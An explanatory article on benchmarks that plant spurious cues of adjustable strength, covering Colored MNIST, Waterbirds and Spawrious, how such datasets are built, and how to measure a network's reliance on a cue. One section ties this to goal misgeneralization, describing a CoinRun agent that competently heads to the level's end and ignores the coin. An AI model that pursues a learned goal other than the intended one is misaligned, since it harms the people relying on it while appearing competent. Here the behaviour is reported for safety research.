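# Benchmarks with adjustable spurious cues and what they show about misgeneralization

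## What an adjustable spurious cue is

In machine learning, a spurious cue is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not define it. In a standard example from image classification, most training pictures of cows show them on green pasture, and most pictures of camels show them in the desert. A program that learns from these pictures can label nearly all of them correctly by checking the colour of the ground, but it will then mislabel a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses this example to motivate a practical definition: a correlation is spurious if we have no reason to expect it to keep holding as it did before.

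An adjustable spurious cue is a spurious cue that a researcher deliberately adds to the data at a chosen strength. The researcher trains a model on data where the cue and the correct answer go together, then breaks the link and checks whether the model's predictions follow the cue or the correct answer. Some of the interest in these experiments comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a capable system might learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

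### Colored MNIST

The simplest widely used case is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour in a chosen fraction of each set. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of the other and only 10% of the test set.

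The training distribution is the mix of images and labels the model learns from, and the test distribution is the mix it is later scored on. In this example, the two differ only in how often colour agrees with the label. Shape is the core feature, the property that defines the right answer (random flips aside) and still does after the data change. Colour is the spurious cue, and the cue strength is the share of training examples in which colour agrees with the label. "Red means 1" is a shortcut, a decision rule that uses the cue in place of the core feature. A red 3 or a green 7 is a conflict example, because its shape indicates one answer and its colour the other.

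Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize its average error on the pooled training data, with no correction for colour. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset to show where ERM fails and to test a remedy, invariant risk minimization, which uses the difference in cue strength between the two training sets.

### What the best rule does

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the recipe, puts 30,000 images in each of its two training sets. Colour matches the label in 80% of one set and 90% of the other, so it is right in 85% of the training images overall. Shape is right in only 75%, so ordinary training ought to favour colour.

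Given the label, errors in shape and colour are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Both features are right in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images and both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75%, and in all of these images they give the same answer. The remaining 32.5% are conflict examples, with colour right in 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% of images and shape right in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%. Because colour is right in about two-thirds of conflicts, the rule with the fewest training errors always predicts from colour. It scores 85% on the training data and 10% at test, while a rule that uses only the digit's shape scores 75% on both.

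Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the dataset to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and solved for the best predictor exactly. They also found that the predictor's yes-or-no answer always matches the colour and is wrong 90% of the time at test. Shape, the core feature, affects the predictor's confidence but never changes its answer. On a scale where 1 means certainty, the output has a strength of 0.89 when shape and colour agree and 0.31 when they conflict.

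The colour depends on the label after the random flips, so it holds information about the flipped labels that the shape lacks. If the colour depended on the digit itself, with the same rate of mismatches, it would match the final label in only 67.5% of the pooled training images, and the best rule would use the shape.

As the colour cue gets stronger, the best rule switches abruptly from following shape to following colour. If *s* is the share of training images in which shape is right and *c* is the share in which colour is right, then following colour when the two conflict is better if *c*(1 − *s*) is larger than *s*(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *c* > *s*. With a quarter of the labels flipped, *s* is 75%, so the switch happens when *c* passes 75%.

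| Colour strength in training | Share of conflict examples | Colour right in conflicts | Best rule follows | Its training accuracy | Its test accuracy (colour at 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 1 in 3 | shape | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 1 in 2 | either | 75% | 10% to 75% |
| 85% | 32.5% | about 2 in 3 | colour | 85% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | all | colour | 100% | 10% |

Raising colour strength from 74% to 76% increases the best possible training score by one point, but the test score of whichever rule does best in training falls from 75% to 10%. Someone who watched only the training score would hardly notice the change. At exactly 75%, every way of settling conflicts between the two rules earns the same training score, so a network's behaviour at that setting comes from the network and the training procedure rather than the data.

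The training data in the last row still distinguish the two rules, because the flipped labels leave one image in four whose colour contradicts its shape, and colour matches the label in all of them. Perfect confounding, meaning training data with no conflict examples, requires clean labels as well as a colour strength of 100%, and both rules then score 100% in training.

Clean labels also matter at lower cue strengths. With no label flips and colour matching the label 85% of the time, shape is never wrong, so the best rule follows shape. If a network still relies on colour, the reason cannot be that colour predicts the label better. A likelier reason is availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists both explanations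 for shortcut learning: the cue may be easier to learn, or the core feature may be noisier. Standard Colored MNIST plausibly has both properties, so we cannot tell from a failure on it which one was responsible.

### What trained networks score

Real networks score close to the calculated figures. Over ten runs of ordinary training, Arjovsky and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The training figure is above 85%, the most that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network had probably memorized some individual images. The test figure is above the 10% that a pure colour rule would get. If the network always followed shape and colour when they agreed, 17.1% means that it followed shape in roughly one in nine of the cases where they conflicted. The two deviations may be connected, because a network has to use something other than colour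 to memorize a training image whose colour is misleading.

The exact figure also depends on how the experimenters tune the network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the test in DomainBed, their testbed for comparing methods on data that differ from the training data. When they chose the training settings by accuracy on held-out training data, ordinary training scored 10.0% on the reversed colours, as the arithmetic predicts. It scored 30.0% when they chose the settings by accuracy on data like the test set, a 20-point difference from tuning alone. The gap between their 10.0% and the original 17.1% is harder to interpret because, as *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) warns, DomainBed's experimental settings for Colored MNIST are quite different from those in earlier work. For example, the original network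 was fully connected and took images of 14 × 14 pixels, while DomainBed used a small convolutional network.

All three scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, and none reflects an inability to recognize digits. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network on greyscale copies of the images, which removed the colour cue. That network scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, close to the 75% ceiling.

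### Why researchers plant the cue

Natural data contain many spurious cues. The *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* survey mentions medical models for pneumonia and dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality, and image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags. It describes datasets of this kind as important case studies but less suited to controlled experiments.

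The main problem with a naturally occurring cue is that nobody can be sure which features a model should use. A hospital identifier, for instance, may carry real information if one hospital takes sicker patients, in which case a model that uses it is partly right. When researchers plant a cue, they write the rule that produces the labels. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note about synthetic datasets, we know beforehand which features will generalize.

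Planting a cue also lets the researcher change it while keeping the rest of the image fixed. If a model's answer changes when the same handwritten 7 is painted green instead of red, colour caused the change. Replacing the pasture behind a cow also alters the lighting and outlines, so a changed answer is harder to attribute to the pasture alone. The researcher can also swap the roles of the two features. Kamath and colleagues ran a version of Colored MNIST in which colour kept a stable link to the label and the digit's link changed at test. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on its role in the task.

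Researchers can also set a planted cue to any strength and train a new model from scratch at each one, whereas a natural dataset has a fixed cue strength. The runs are small, so they are easy to repeat. The original Colored MNIST network trains for 501 steps, and Kamath and colleagues repeated their runs 100 times with different random settings and data splits. Repetition matters because two runs on the same data can produce models that follow different rules.

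Adjustable cues have the drawback of being artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in DomainBed in which moving to new data changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, the images look different but the labels probably mean the same. It is also hard to think of a natural process that would suddenly reduce a cue's reliability from 85% to 10%. And a network that fails on standard Colored MNIST has still found the rule with the fewest training errors, which is the goal of ordinary training. The failure shows that good training scores do not guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule, but on its own it is weak evidence that networks tend to learn easy cues over better ones.

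### The link to goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is the corresponding failure in systems that act. The system stays competent in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, in the platform game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

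The reward in that experiment was correct, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin. The failure therefore differs from the more familiar one in which designers reward the wrong thing, and from what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization, where the system acts incompetently in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than capability misgeneralization, because an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

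Classifiers can serve as small models of goal misgeneralization because the underlying logic is the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from two learned functions that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as its random initial values. The paper's formal definition is based only on what the system does and is able to do, so the system need not have an inner desire or represent a goal internally. In Colored MNIST the two functions are "read the digit" and "read the colour"; in the coin game they are "go to the coin" and "go right". The coin corresponds to the core feature, the right-hand end to the spurious cue, and a level with the coin somewhere else to a conflict example.

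The match is imperfect in at least two ways. Langosco and colleagues point out that a classifier's capabilities are hard to separate from its goals. An agent that clears every obstacle on its way to the wrong place is visibly still competent, but a wrong label gives no evidence that the classifier is. The greyscale result helps only a little, because it comes from a separately trained network and doesn't prove that the network trained on coloured images had learned to read digits.

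Standard Colored MNIST also differs from the coin game in its feedback. In the coin game, both goals earned full reward during training. In standard Colored MNIST, the colour shortcut fits the training labels better than the intended rule, with 85% accuracy against 75%. The perfectly confounded version, with clean labels and colour at 100%, is closer to the coin game because both rules fit the training data equally well, so which one the network learns depends entirely on the network and the way it learns.

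## Building the dataset

A researcher building one of these datasets chooses how often the cue matches the label, how easy the cue is to detect, how hard the core feature is to learn, how many labels are wrong, and how many cues there are. These choices interact, and a careless one can produce a failure that looks like a preference for shortcuts but has another cause.

### Cue strength

Waterbirds is the best-known dataset of this kind after Colored MNIST. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of a standard collection of bird photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each type are on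 the matching background.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training images for each combination of bird and background. The 95% row below gives those counts, which total 4,795 images (3,682 of landbirds and 1,113 of waterbirds). The other rows show what the counts would be for the same birds at other cue strengths.

| Cue strength | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Conflict examples |
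|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,946 | 736 | 890 | 223 | 959 |
| 95% | 3,498 | 184 | 1,057 | 56 | 240 |
| 99% | 3,645 | 37 | 1,102 | 11 | 48 |
| 100% | 3,682 | 0 | 1,113 | 0 | 0 |

A strong cue makes reliance on the background easier to detect, but it leaves few examples that contradict the shortcut. At 99%, only 11 photographs show a waterbird on land, and a network can memorize them. Something similar happened even at 95% in the 2019 experiments, where a network trained in the ordinary way labelled every training image correctly, including all the conflict examples, but scored only 60.0% at test on its worst combination of bird and background.

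The test set needs different proportions from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each type of bird on each background, which gives 642 test images of waterbirds on land. The training proportions would give about 64, and a single error would then change accuracy on that group by more than 1.5 points.

Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a land background predicts the type of bird better than a water background does. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 98% of the birds on land are landbirds, but only 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. In the 80% version, only 55% of the birds on water would be waterbirds. Below a cue strength of about 77%, most birds on water would be landbirds, and a program that saw only the background would be most accurate if it always answered "landbird". Researchers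 studying weak cues should therefore balance the classes first.

Benchmarks also differ in which cue they give to examples where the cue is not deliberately matched to the label. Waterbirds gives these examples the opposite background. The graph datasets of *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for comparing the internal representations of networks, give them the cue for a randomly drawn label, which is sometimes the right one. With two equally likely labels, deliberately matching the cue in 80% of examples under the *ReSi* rule therefore makes it right in 90% of them.

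At 100%, the data are perfectly confounded, so the rule the network learns reflects its own tendencies. *AIM* (2025) uses this version of Waterbirds as well as the 95% version. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) applies the idea to several features, each of which predicts the training label equally well. It then tests the network on combinations in which the features disagree and scores it once for each feature, as if that feature defined the label.

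The disadvantage of perfect confounding is that it leaves no conflict examples for the remedies that rely on them. One such remedy is group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It gives more weight to whichever combination of label and cue has the highest loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that group DRO cannot repair a model if the misleading cue is present in every example.

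### Perfect, semi-perfect and soft shortcuts

The same survey divides shortcuts into perfect, semi-perfect and soft. A perfect shortcut occurs in every example of one class and in no other class. A semi-perfect shortcut also occurs in only one class, but some examples of that class lack it. A soft shortcut is more loosely associated with a class and can appear in others. The survey classifies the shortcut in Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with an added feature that gives away the class, as perfect, and those in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST as soft.

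*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a good but imperfect example. It contains about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). One version has two training sets. Bulldogs are in the jungle in 97% of their pictures in one set and 87% in the other, and on a beach in the rest. Each of the other breeds has its own main background, with the rest of its pictures on a beach. In the test set, every breed appears on a background that was another breed's main background in training.

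Only bulldogs appear in the jungle during training, so "jungle means bulldog" is never wrong there. The beach pictures neither reward nor contradict the shortcut. A model could get a perfect training score by using the background wherever it identifies the breed and looking at the dog only on the beach. The equivalent rule in Waterbirds would mislabel 240 training images. A semi-perfect cue therefore leaves less evidence against the shortcut than a soft cue of the same strength, and scores from the two kinds of dataset are not directly comparable.

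### How easy the cue is to read

SpuCoMNIST lets researchers change how available a cue is without changing its strength. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, made it by placing MNIST digits on coloured patches. In their experiments, each of five classes contained two consecutive digits, and 99.5% of its images had the colour assigned to that class. They varied the size of the patch and, separately, how widely its pixels could be spread.

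In these 2023 runs with a small network, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (its accuracy on the combination of label and cue it handled worst) was 0.0% with a large patch, 66.0% with a medium one and 97.0% with a small one. Letting the coloured pixels vary more in position raised it from 44.6% to 86.4%. Cue strength alone is therefore a poor guide to how a network will behave. Contrast should matter too, since a faint tint is harder to detect than a bright one, but the documentation for SpuCo, the software package that includes the dataset, lists no separate setting for it.

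A spurious cue's availability matters even when the cue perfectly predicts the label. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, placed digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background always revealed the label. With four backgrounds per digit, a small network scored 37.5% when tested on digits with other digits' backgrounds. With eight it scored 71.3%, and with 32 or more it scored above 91%. With more backgrounds, the network had more to memorize, but it also saw each one in fewer images.

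How easy a cue is to use also depends on the network. With eight backgrounds per digit, a network with nearly three times as many parameters scored only 13.0%, plausibly because it could memorize more of the backgrounds. Changing the formula for the training error also lowered the small network's score by about 33 points. Researchers should therefore try several levels of availability on the network they are testing. If the cue is too obvious, every score may be near zero, while a cue too faint for the network to detect can make the network look robust.

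### How hard the core feature is

To test whether a network prefers an easy feature, researchers usually make the core feature harder to learn than the cue. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) does this with points on a plane. Each point has a label *A* and a second property *B*. *B* always equals *A* in the linked part of the data and is independent of *A* in the rest. The shortcut is to predict *A* from *B*.

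In their Circles dataset, *A* moves a point left or right and *B* moves it up or down:

*X*₁ = (2*A* − 1)*μ*₁ + *R* cos *Θ*
*X*₂ = (2*B* − 1)*μ*₂ + *R* sin *Θ*

Here *R* and *Θ* scatter the points around the centre of a cluster, up to a maximum radius of 2, and the values of *μ* set the distance between clusters. When both *μ* values are 2.5, there is a gap between the clusters, and a vertical line predicts *A* without error. When both are 1.5, the clusters overlap, and horizontal position no longer determines the label of every point.

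Their Windmill dataset makes the core feature difficult but still perfectly reliable. The arms of a windmill-shaped pattern belong alternately to the two values of *A*, while *B* determines whether a point lies in the inner or the outer half. A single circle is enough to separate the values of *B*. To read *A*, a network has to follow the arms, which bend by an angle of

*Θ*ₒff = (π/6) sin(π*λ*ₒff *R* / *r*ₘₐₓ)

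where *R* is the distance from the centre and *r*ₘₐₓ is the radius of the pattern. Raising *λ*ₒff adds bends, which makes *A* harder to read and leaves *B* as easy as before.

In the 2023 experiments, networks of a given size relied more on the cue as the arms became more bent, and larger networks relied on it less. But on the overlapping Circles, larger networks relied more on the cue when there was little unlinked data. When the clusters were well separated, even ordinary training was robust until about 99% of the data were linked. The effect of network size therefore depends on whether the core feature is merely hard to learn or cannot fully determine the answer.

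*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) defines difficulty more exactly, using strings of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label is the product of ten chosen entries and the cue is the product of four others. The computation needed to learn such a product grows exponentially with the number of entries in it, which researchers can set separately for the label and the cue. They can also replace the products with "staircase" functions, which are much easier to learn at the same length because a network can learn them one term at a time.

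A core feature can also be too hard to learn. When Joshi and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds from random starting values, even a method that balanced all four combinations of bird and background scored only 50.6% on the worst combination, about chance. The dataset is too small for a network to learn the difference between the birds from scratch, so researchers normally start with a network already trained on other photographs. It is then unclear whether a remedy taught the network to recognize birds or only made it use features it had already learned.

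A useful check is to remove the cue, as in the greyscale test on Colored MNIST, and see whether a network can still classify the images. Hidayat's small network scored about 94% on digits without backgrounds, so the digits were clear enough for it to classify. In response to the problem with Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues assembled SpuCoAnimals, a larger set of natural photographs on which networks can be trained from scratch.

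### Wrong labels

Label noise makes a dataset more realistic, since natural data contain mistakes, but it complicates the results. It makes the core feature less reliable, as in Colored MNIST, and also creates false conflict examples. If someone relabels a digit at random without changing its colour, the image can look like one of the rare examples in its new class that have the wrong colour.

Even a little label noise matters when real conflict examples are scarce. In SpuCoMNIST at 99.5% strength, if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, about one in six apparent conflict examples is mislabeled. Joshi and colleagues found that this amount of noise reduced the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 74.8% to 56.9%. The noise did not affect ordinary training, whose worst-group accuracy was already 0.0% because the cue was so easy. SpuCoMNIST can also corrupt the digits and leave the labels correct,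 so researchers can test the effects of unreadable core features and wrong labels separately.

Waterbirds has unintended label noise. *MaskTune* (2022) reported that some landbirds were labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and offered a corrected version. The error persists in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), whose species list has the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. All three names contain the letters "tern", so the likely cause is a text search for terns.

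If those species have an average number of photographs, they account for about 70 training images, a sizeable number compared with the 240 intended conflict examples. Most of these 70 would show a landbird on water with the label "waterbird", which rewards a model for using the shortcut.

### More cues and groups of classes

Most of these datasets have a single cue, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out a common problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a model may switch to an unknown shortcut when researchers remove the one they identified. A dataset with several known cues lets researchers check whether a model switches from one to another.

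However, each extra cue sharply reduces the number of images in which every cue points to the wrong class. If Waterbirds had a second, independent cue of 95% strength, only about 12 of its 4,795 training images would be of this kind. SpuCoAnimals avoids this problem by giving each pair of classes its own cue, with water or land backgrounds for the birds and indoor or outdoor backgrounds for small and large dogs.

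A cue can also be correlated with a group of classes. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, bulldogs and dachshunds share two backgrounds in training, while labradors and corgis share two others. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test set. Lynch and colleagues compare this to two groups of animals that exchange territories when they migrate.

In this version, the background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the model has to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. A model that combined the two cues this way would be right on every training image and wrong on every test image, even though it could tell a bulldog from a dachshund. The design can therefore reveal partial reliance on a cue if the researcher records which breeds the model confuses. Each background occurs with two breeds, but the background is perfectly confounded with the pair of breeds, so the design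 doesn't fit neatly into the survey's semi-perfect category.

The one-to-one and many-to-many versions of Spawrious each come in easy, medium and hard forms, which differ in which backgrounds go with which breeds. In the 2023 experiments, one network with ordinary training scored 72%, 70% and 66% on the one-to-one forms, and 73%, 51% and 47% on the many-to-many forms. Lynch and colleagues set the levels by how well ordinary training did and offer no theoretical explanation for the differences. "Hard" therefore describes results on particular combinations and is not a setting that can be applied to a new dataset.

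### Ways of making the data

The choice of material limits which properties the builder can adjust.

| Dataset | Material | Core feature | Spurious cue | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles and Windmill | points on a plane | horizontal position, or arm of the windmill | vertical position, or distance from the centre | share of linked data; overlap and shape of clusters; number and bends of arms |
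| Boolean data | strings of +1 and −1 | function of some entries | function of other entries | cue strength; type and complexity of each function; number of irrelevant entries |
| SpuCoMNIST | digits on coloured patches | digit | colour | number and size of classes; patch size and spread; wrong labels; corrupted digits |
| Waterbirds | cut-out birds on photographs | type of bird | background | cue strength; choice of species and scenes |
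| Spawrious | generated pictures | dog breed | background | cue strength; breed–background combinations; fur, pose and time of day |

Abstract data give the most control, and the builder can produce as many examples as needed. But we may learn little about image recognition from small networks that sort points or strings. Qiu and colleagues partly address this concern by showing similar learning curves on their strings, coloured digits and Waterbirds, though similar curves don't guarantee that every result will carry over.

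Edited digits keep most of that control and add real handwriting, but a coloured patch is much simpler than a natural background. Pasted photographs have more realistic features, and because each bird's outline is known, a researcher can put the same bird on a different background. However, the supply of bird photographs limits the size of the dataset, and the composites can look unnatural.

A text-to-image model can supply a nearly unlimited number of pictures. Lynch and colleagues filled in a prompt with a breed, a background and details such as the pose, then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so they ran a captioning program and kept only pictures whose captions contained the right keywords. But a caption with the word "dog" does not confirm that the dog is a corgi. Each picture is also generated separately, so the pipeline does not provide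 the same dog on two backgrounds.

Waterbirds and Spawrious are still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes prompts that ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to name the type of bird or dog and ignore the background.

### Construction errors

A planted cue may not be the only one in the data. Some of the Waterbirds backgrounds already contain birds, as *MaskTune* also reported, so a picture labeled "landbird" can also show a waterbird. The unequal class sizes are another unplanned cue, because a model can get 77% of the training images right by always answering "landbird". Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues found a smaller effect, with worst-group accuracy rising from 65.7% to 71.7%. Spawrious has equal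 classes from the start.

Another mistake is to change cue strength and sample size together. Deleting conflict examples strengthens the cue but also shrinks the dataset. Keeping the total fixed avoids that, but in the Waterbirds table the number of conflict examples still falls from 959 at 80% to 48 at 99%. A lower score at 99% could come from the stronger correlation or from too few conflict examples to learn from.

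Qiu and colleagues found that the amount of data matters separately from cue strength. With an endless supply of new strings, their network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99% strength, but it did worse when the data were limited. Keeping 240 conflict examples in a dataset takes 1,200 images at 80% strength and 24,000 at 99%. Since the total and the number of conflict examples cannot both stay fixed as strength changes, the best design is to run one series with a fixed total and another with a fixed number of conflict examples, then compare them.

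Anyone making new versions of Waterbirds should also regenerate the original 95% version. Sagawa and colleagues released a script for making variants, but it does not reproduce their published dataset exactly, because the random choices differ. A new version made with the script would therefore differ from the published one in more than cue strength.

A test set can mislead if it introduces new content while breaking the link between cue and label. BAR, a dataset of human actions described in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), pairs each action with a typical place in training, such as climbing with a rock wall, and shows the actions in different places at test. A model that fails may have relied on the rock wall, or it may perform poorly on unfamiliar scenes.

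Hidayat tested reshuffled and new backgrounds separately. With four backgrounds per digit, his small network scored 37.5% when familiar backgrounds appeared with the wrong digits and 45.7% when the backgrounds were new. Averaging the predictions of eight such networks raised the scores to 42.1% and 67.6%. A familiar background paired with the wrong digit points to a particular wrong answer, while a new background has no learned label, so testing on new backgrounds can make a model look less dependent on the cue than it is. Hidayat therefore bases his conclusions about shortcuts mainly on the reshuffled backgrounds.

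## Measuring how far a model relies on the cue

The simplest measure of reliance is the drop in accuracy when a researcher breaks the link between the cue and the label. Sreekumar and Boddeti, for example, report this drop relative to accuracy on linked data. But the drop depends on the test set as well as the model. If a model's accuracy is *m* on examples where the cue and the core feature match and *q* on conflict examples, then its accuracy on a test set with cue strength *t* is *tm* + (1 − *t*)*q*. For the same model, reducing the cue strength from 95% to 50% lowers accuracy by 0.45(*m* − *q*), and reducing it from 95% to 5% lowers accuracy by twice as much.

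In a two-class task, every wrong answer on a conflict example is the one the cue points to, even if the cue didn't cause the error. Reporting *m* and *q* separately avoids mistaking other errors for reliance on the cue. A model that scores 95% on matching examples and 40% on conflict examples clearly depends on the cue, while one that scores 50% on both may just be guessing. With more classes, it also helps to count how many wrong answers match the cue.

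Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds that had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group. Images of waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data, so a network can get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a point on average. When they stopped training early, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

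A low worst-group score can also have causes other than the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained one network on birds against a plain grey background, so it could not learn a link between scenery and label from those images. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images was 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of a network trained at 95% cue strength. The first network's errors probably came from the unfamiliar scenery or from associations learned in earlier training on other photographs.

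A paired-input test is more direct. The researcher shows the model pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue, such as the same bird on land and on water, and counts how often the answer changes. In a two-class task, *m* − *q* over such pairs equals the share of answers that change towards the cue minus the share that change away from it. These changes can cancel out in this difference, but the count includes both. The count doesn't include cases where the cue changes the model's confidence but not its answer, so recording confidence is also useful.

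Deleting the cue is less reliable than swapping it, because a blank may not be neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues encountered this problem with images whose top half contained a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue. When they blacked out that half, a network could still treat the black area as evidence for a 1, because a 1 normally has fewer white pixels than a 0.

### When it is best to follow the cue

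These measures show that a cue influences a model, but not whether the influence is excessive. When the colours reverse in standard Colored MNIST, the best rule for the training data loses 75 points, and the network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained lost about 70. The network therefore relied on colour slightly less than the best rule did, although its drop alone would suggest severe shortcut learning. If the labels had been clean, the same drop would have been entirely due to excessive reliance on colour.

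Some reliance can be optimal even when the core feature is the better predictor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets from two numerical features whose signs indicate the label. For each feature, the values in the two classes follow bell curves centred at +*μ* and −*μ*, and a larger *μ* makes the sign right more often. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6. For data like these, the best weights are proportional to

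cue: *μ*₁ − 0.6*μ*₂
core feature: *μ*₂ − 0.6*μ*₁

where *μ*₁ belongs to the cue and *μ*₂ to the core feature. If the cue is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, *μ*₁ is 1.04 and *μ*₂ is 1.28, so the weights are 0.27 and 0.66. The best classifier therefore gives the cue about 40% as much weight as the core feature. When the core value is barely negative and the cue is strongly positive, it should side with the cue. Colored MNIST has no such middle ground, because each feature takes only two values and the best answer to every conflict is the same.

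### The reliance score and shortcut bias

To separate excess reliance from the optimal amount, Hermann and colleagues score the trained model and the best classifier on the same test inputs and subtract. They use 900 inputs on a 30 × 30 grid that evenly covers the values of the two features. The score is

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ| − |Σ *ŷ*ᵢ*v*ᵢ| )

where *n* is the number of inputs, *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's answer to input *i*, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the signs (+1 or −1) of the cue and the core feature. The first sum measures how closely the answers follow the cue, and the second how closely they follow the core feature.

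The paper doesn't state how it codes the answers, but its formula matches the range it gives only if *ŷ* is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. The score then runs from −1 (always follows the core feature) to +1 (always follows the cue). Coding *ŷ* as +1 or −1 would double every score.

Suppose a model gives the answer that the cue and the core feature both indicate when they agree, and follows the cue on 75% of conflict inputs of each kind. Half of the 900 inputs are conflicts. Dividing the two sums by 900 gives 0.375 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so reliance is 2 × (0.375 − 0.125) = 0.5. For a model of this kind, the score is the share of conflicts in which it follows the cue minus the share in which it follows the core feature.

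Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the best classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance(model) − reliance(best classifier)

If the best classifier follows the cue in 40% of conflicts, it scores −0.2, and the model's shortcut bias is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. A model that always followed the cue would have a bias of 1.2, so bias can exceed 1, although the paper gives the same range for both measures. With the 85% cue and 90% core feature described above, the best classifier would follow the cue on about 16% of the conflict inputs and score about −0.67.

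For the conflict images in Colored MNIST, the same subtraction leads to a different conclusion than the accuracy drop does. The original network followed colour in about eight of nine conflicts, so its reliance was 0.78. The best rule always follows colour, which gives it a reliance of 1, so the network's shortcut bias was about −0.22.

The score has some limitations. A model that gives the same answer to every input scores 0, as does one that splits conflicts evenly, so researchers should report accuracy alongside the score. An evenly spaced grid also includes combinations that rarely occur in training, where a model's behaviour may matter little. The subtraction requires knowing the best classifier, which is rarely possible with natural data. For Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues plotted networks' accuracy on matching and conflict images at each cue strength against an optimal classifier's,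 and found the networks much more sensitive to the background.

### What a model represents and what it uses

A model can fail on conflict examples because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but gives it too little weight. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal activations. If the probe can predict the core feature, the activations contain that information, though the model's answers may not depend on it.

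In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn a core feature that they hardly use. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested each on the usual images and on images with plain grey backgrounds.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cue strength 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Cue strength 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
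| Cue strength 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without conflict examples could recognize the birds in images without distracting scenery. However, as is usual with Waterbirds, these networks had already been trained on other photographs, in this case a large collection called ImageNet.

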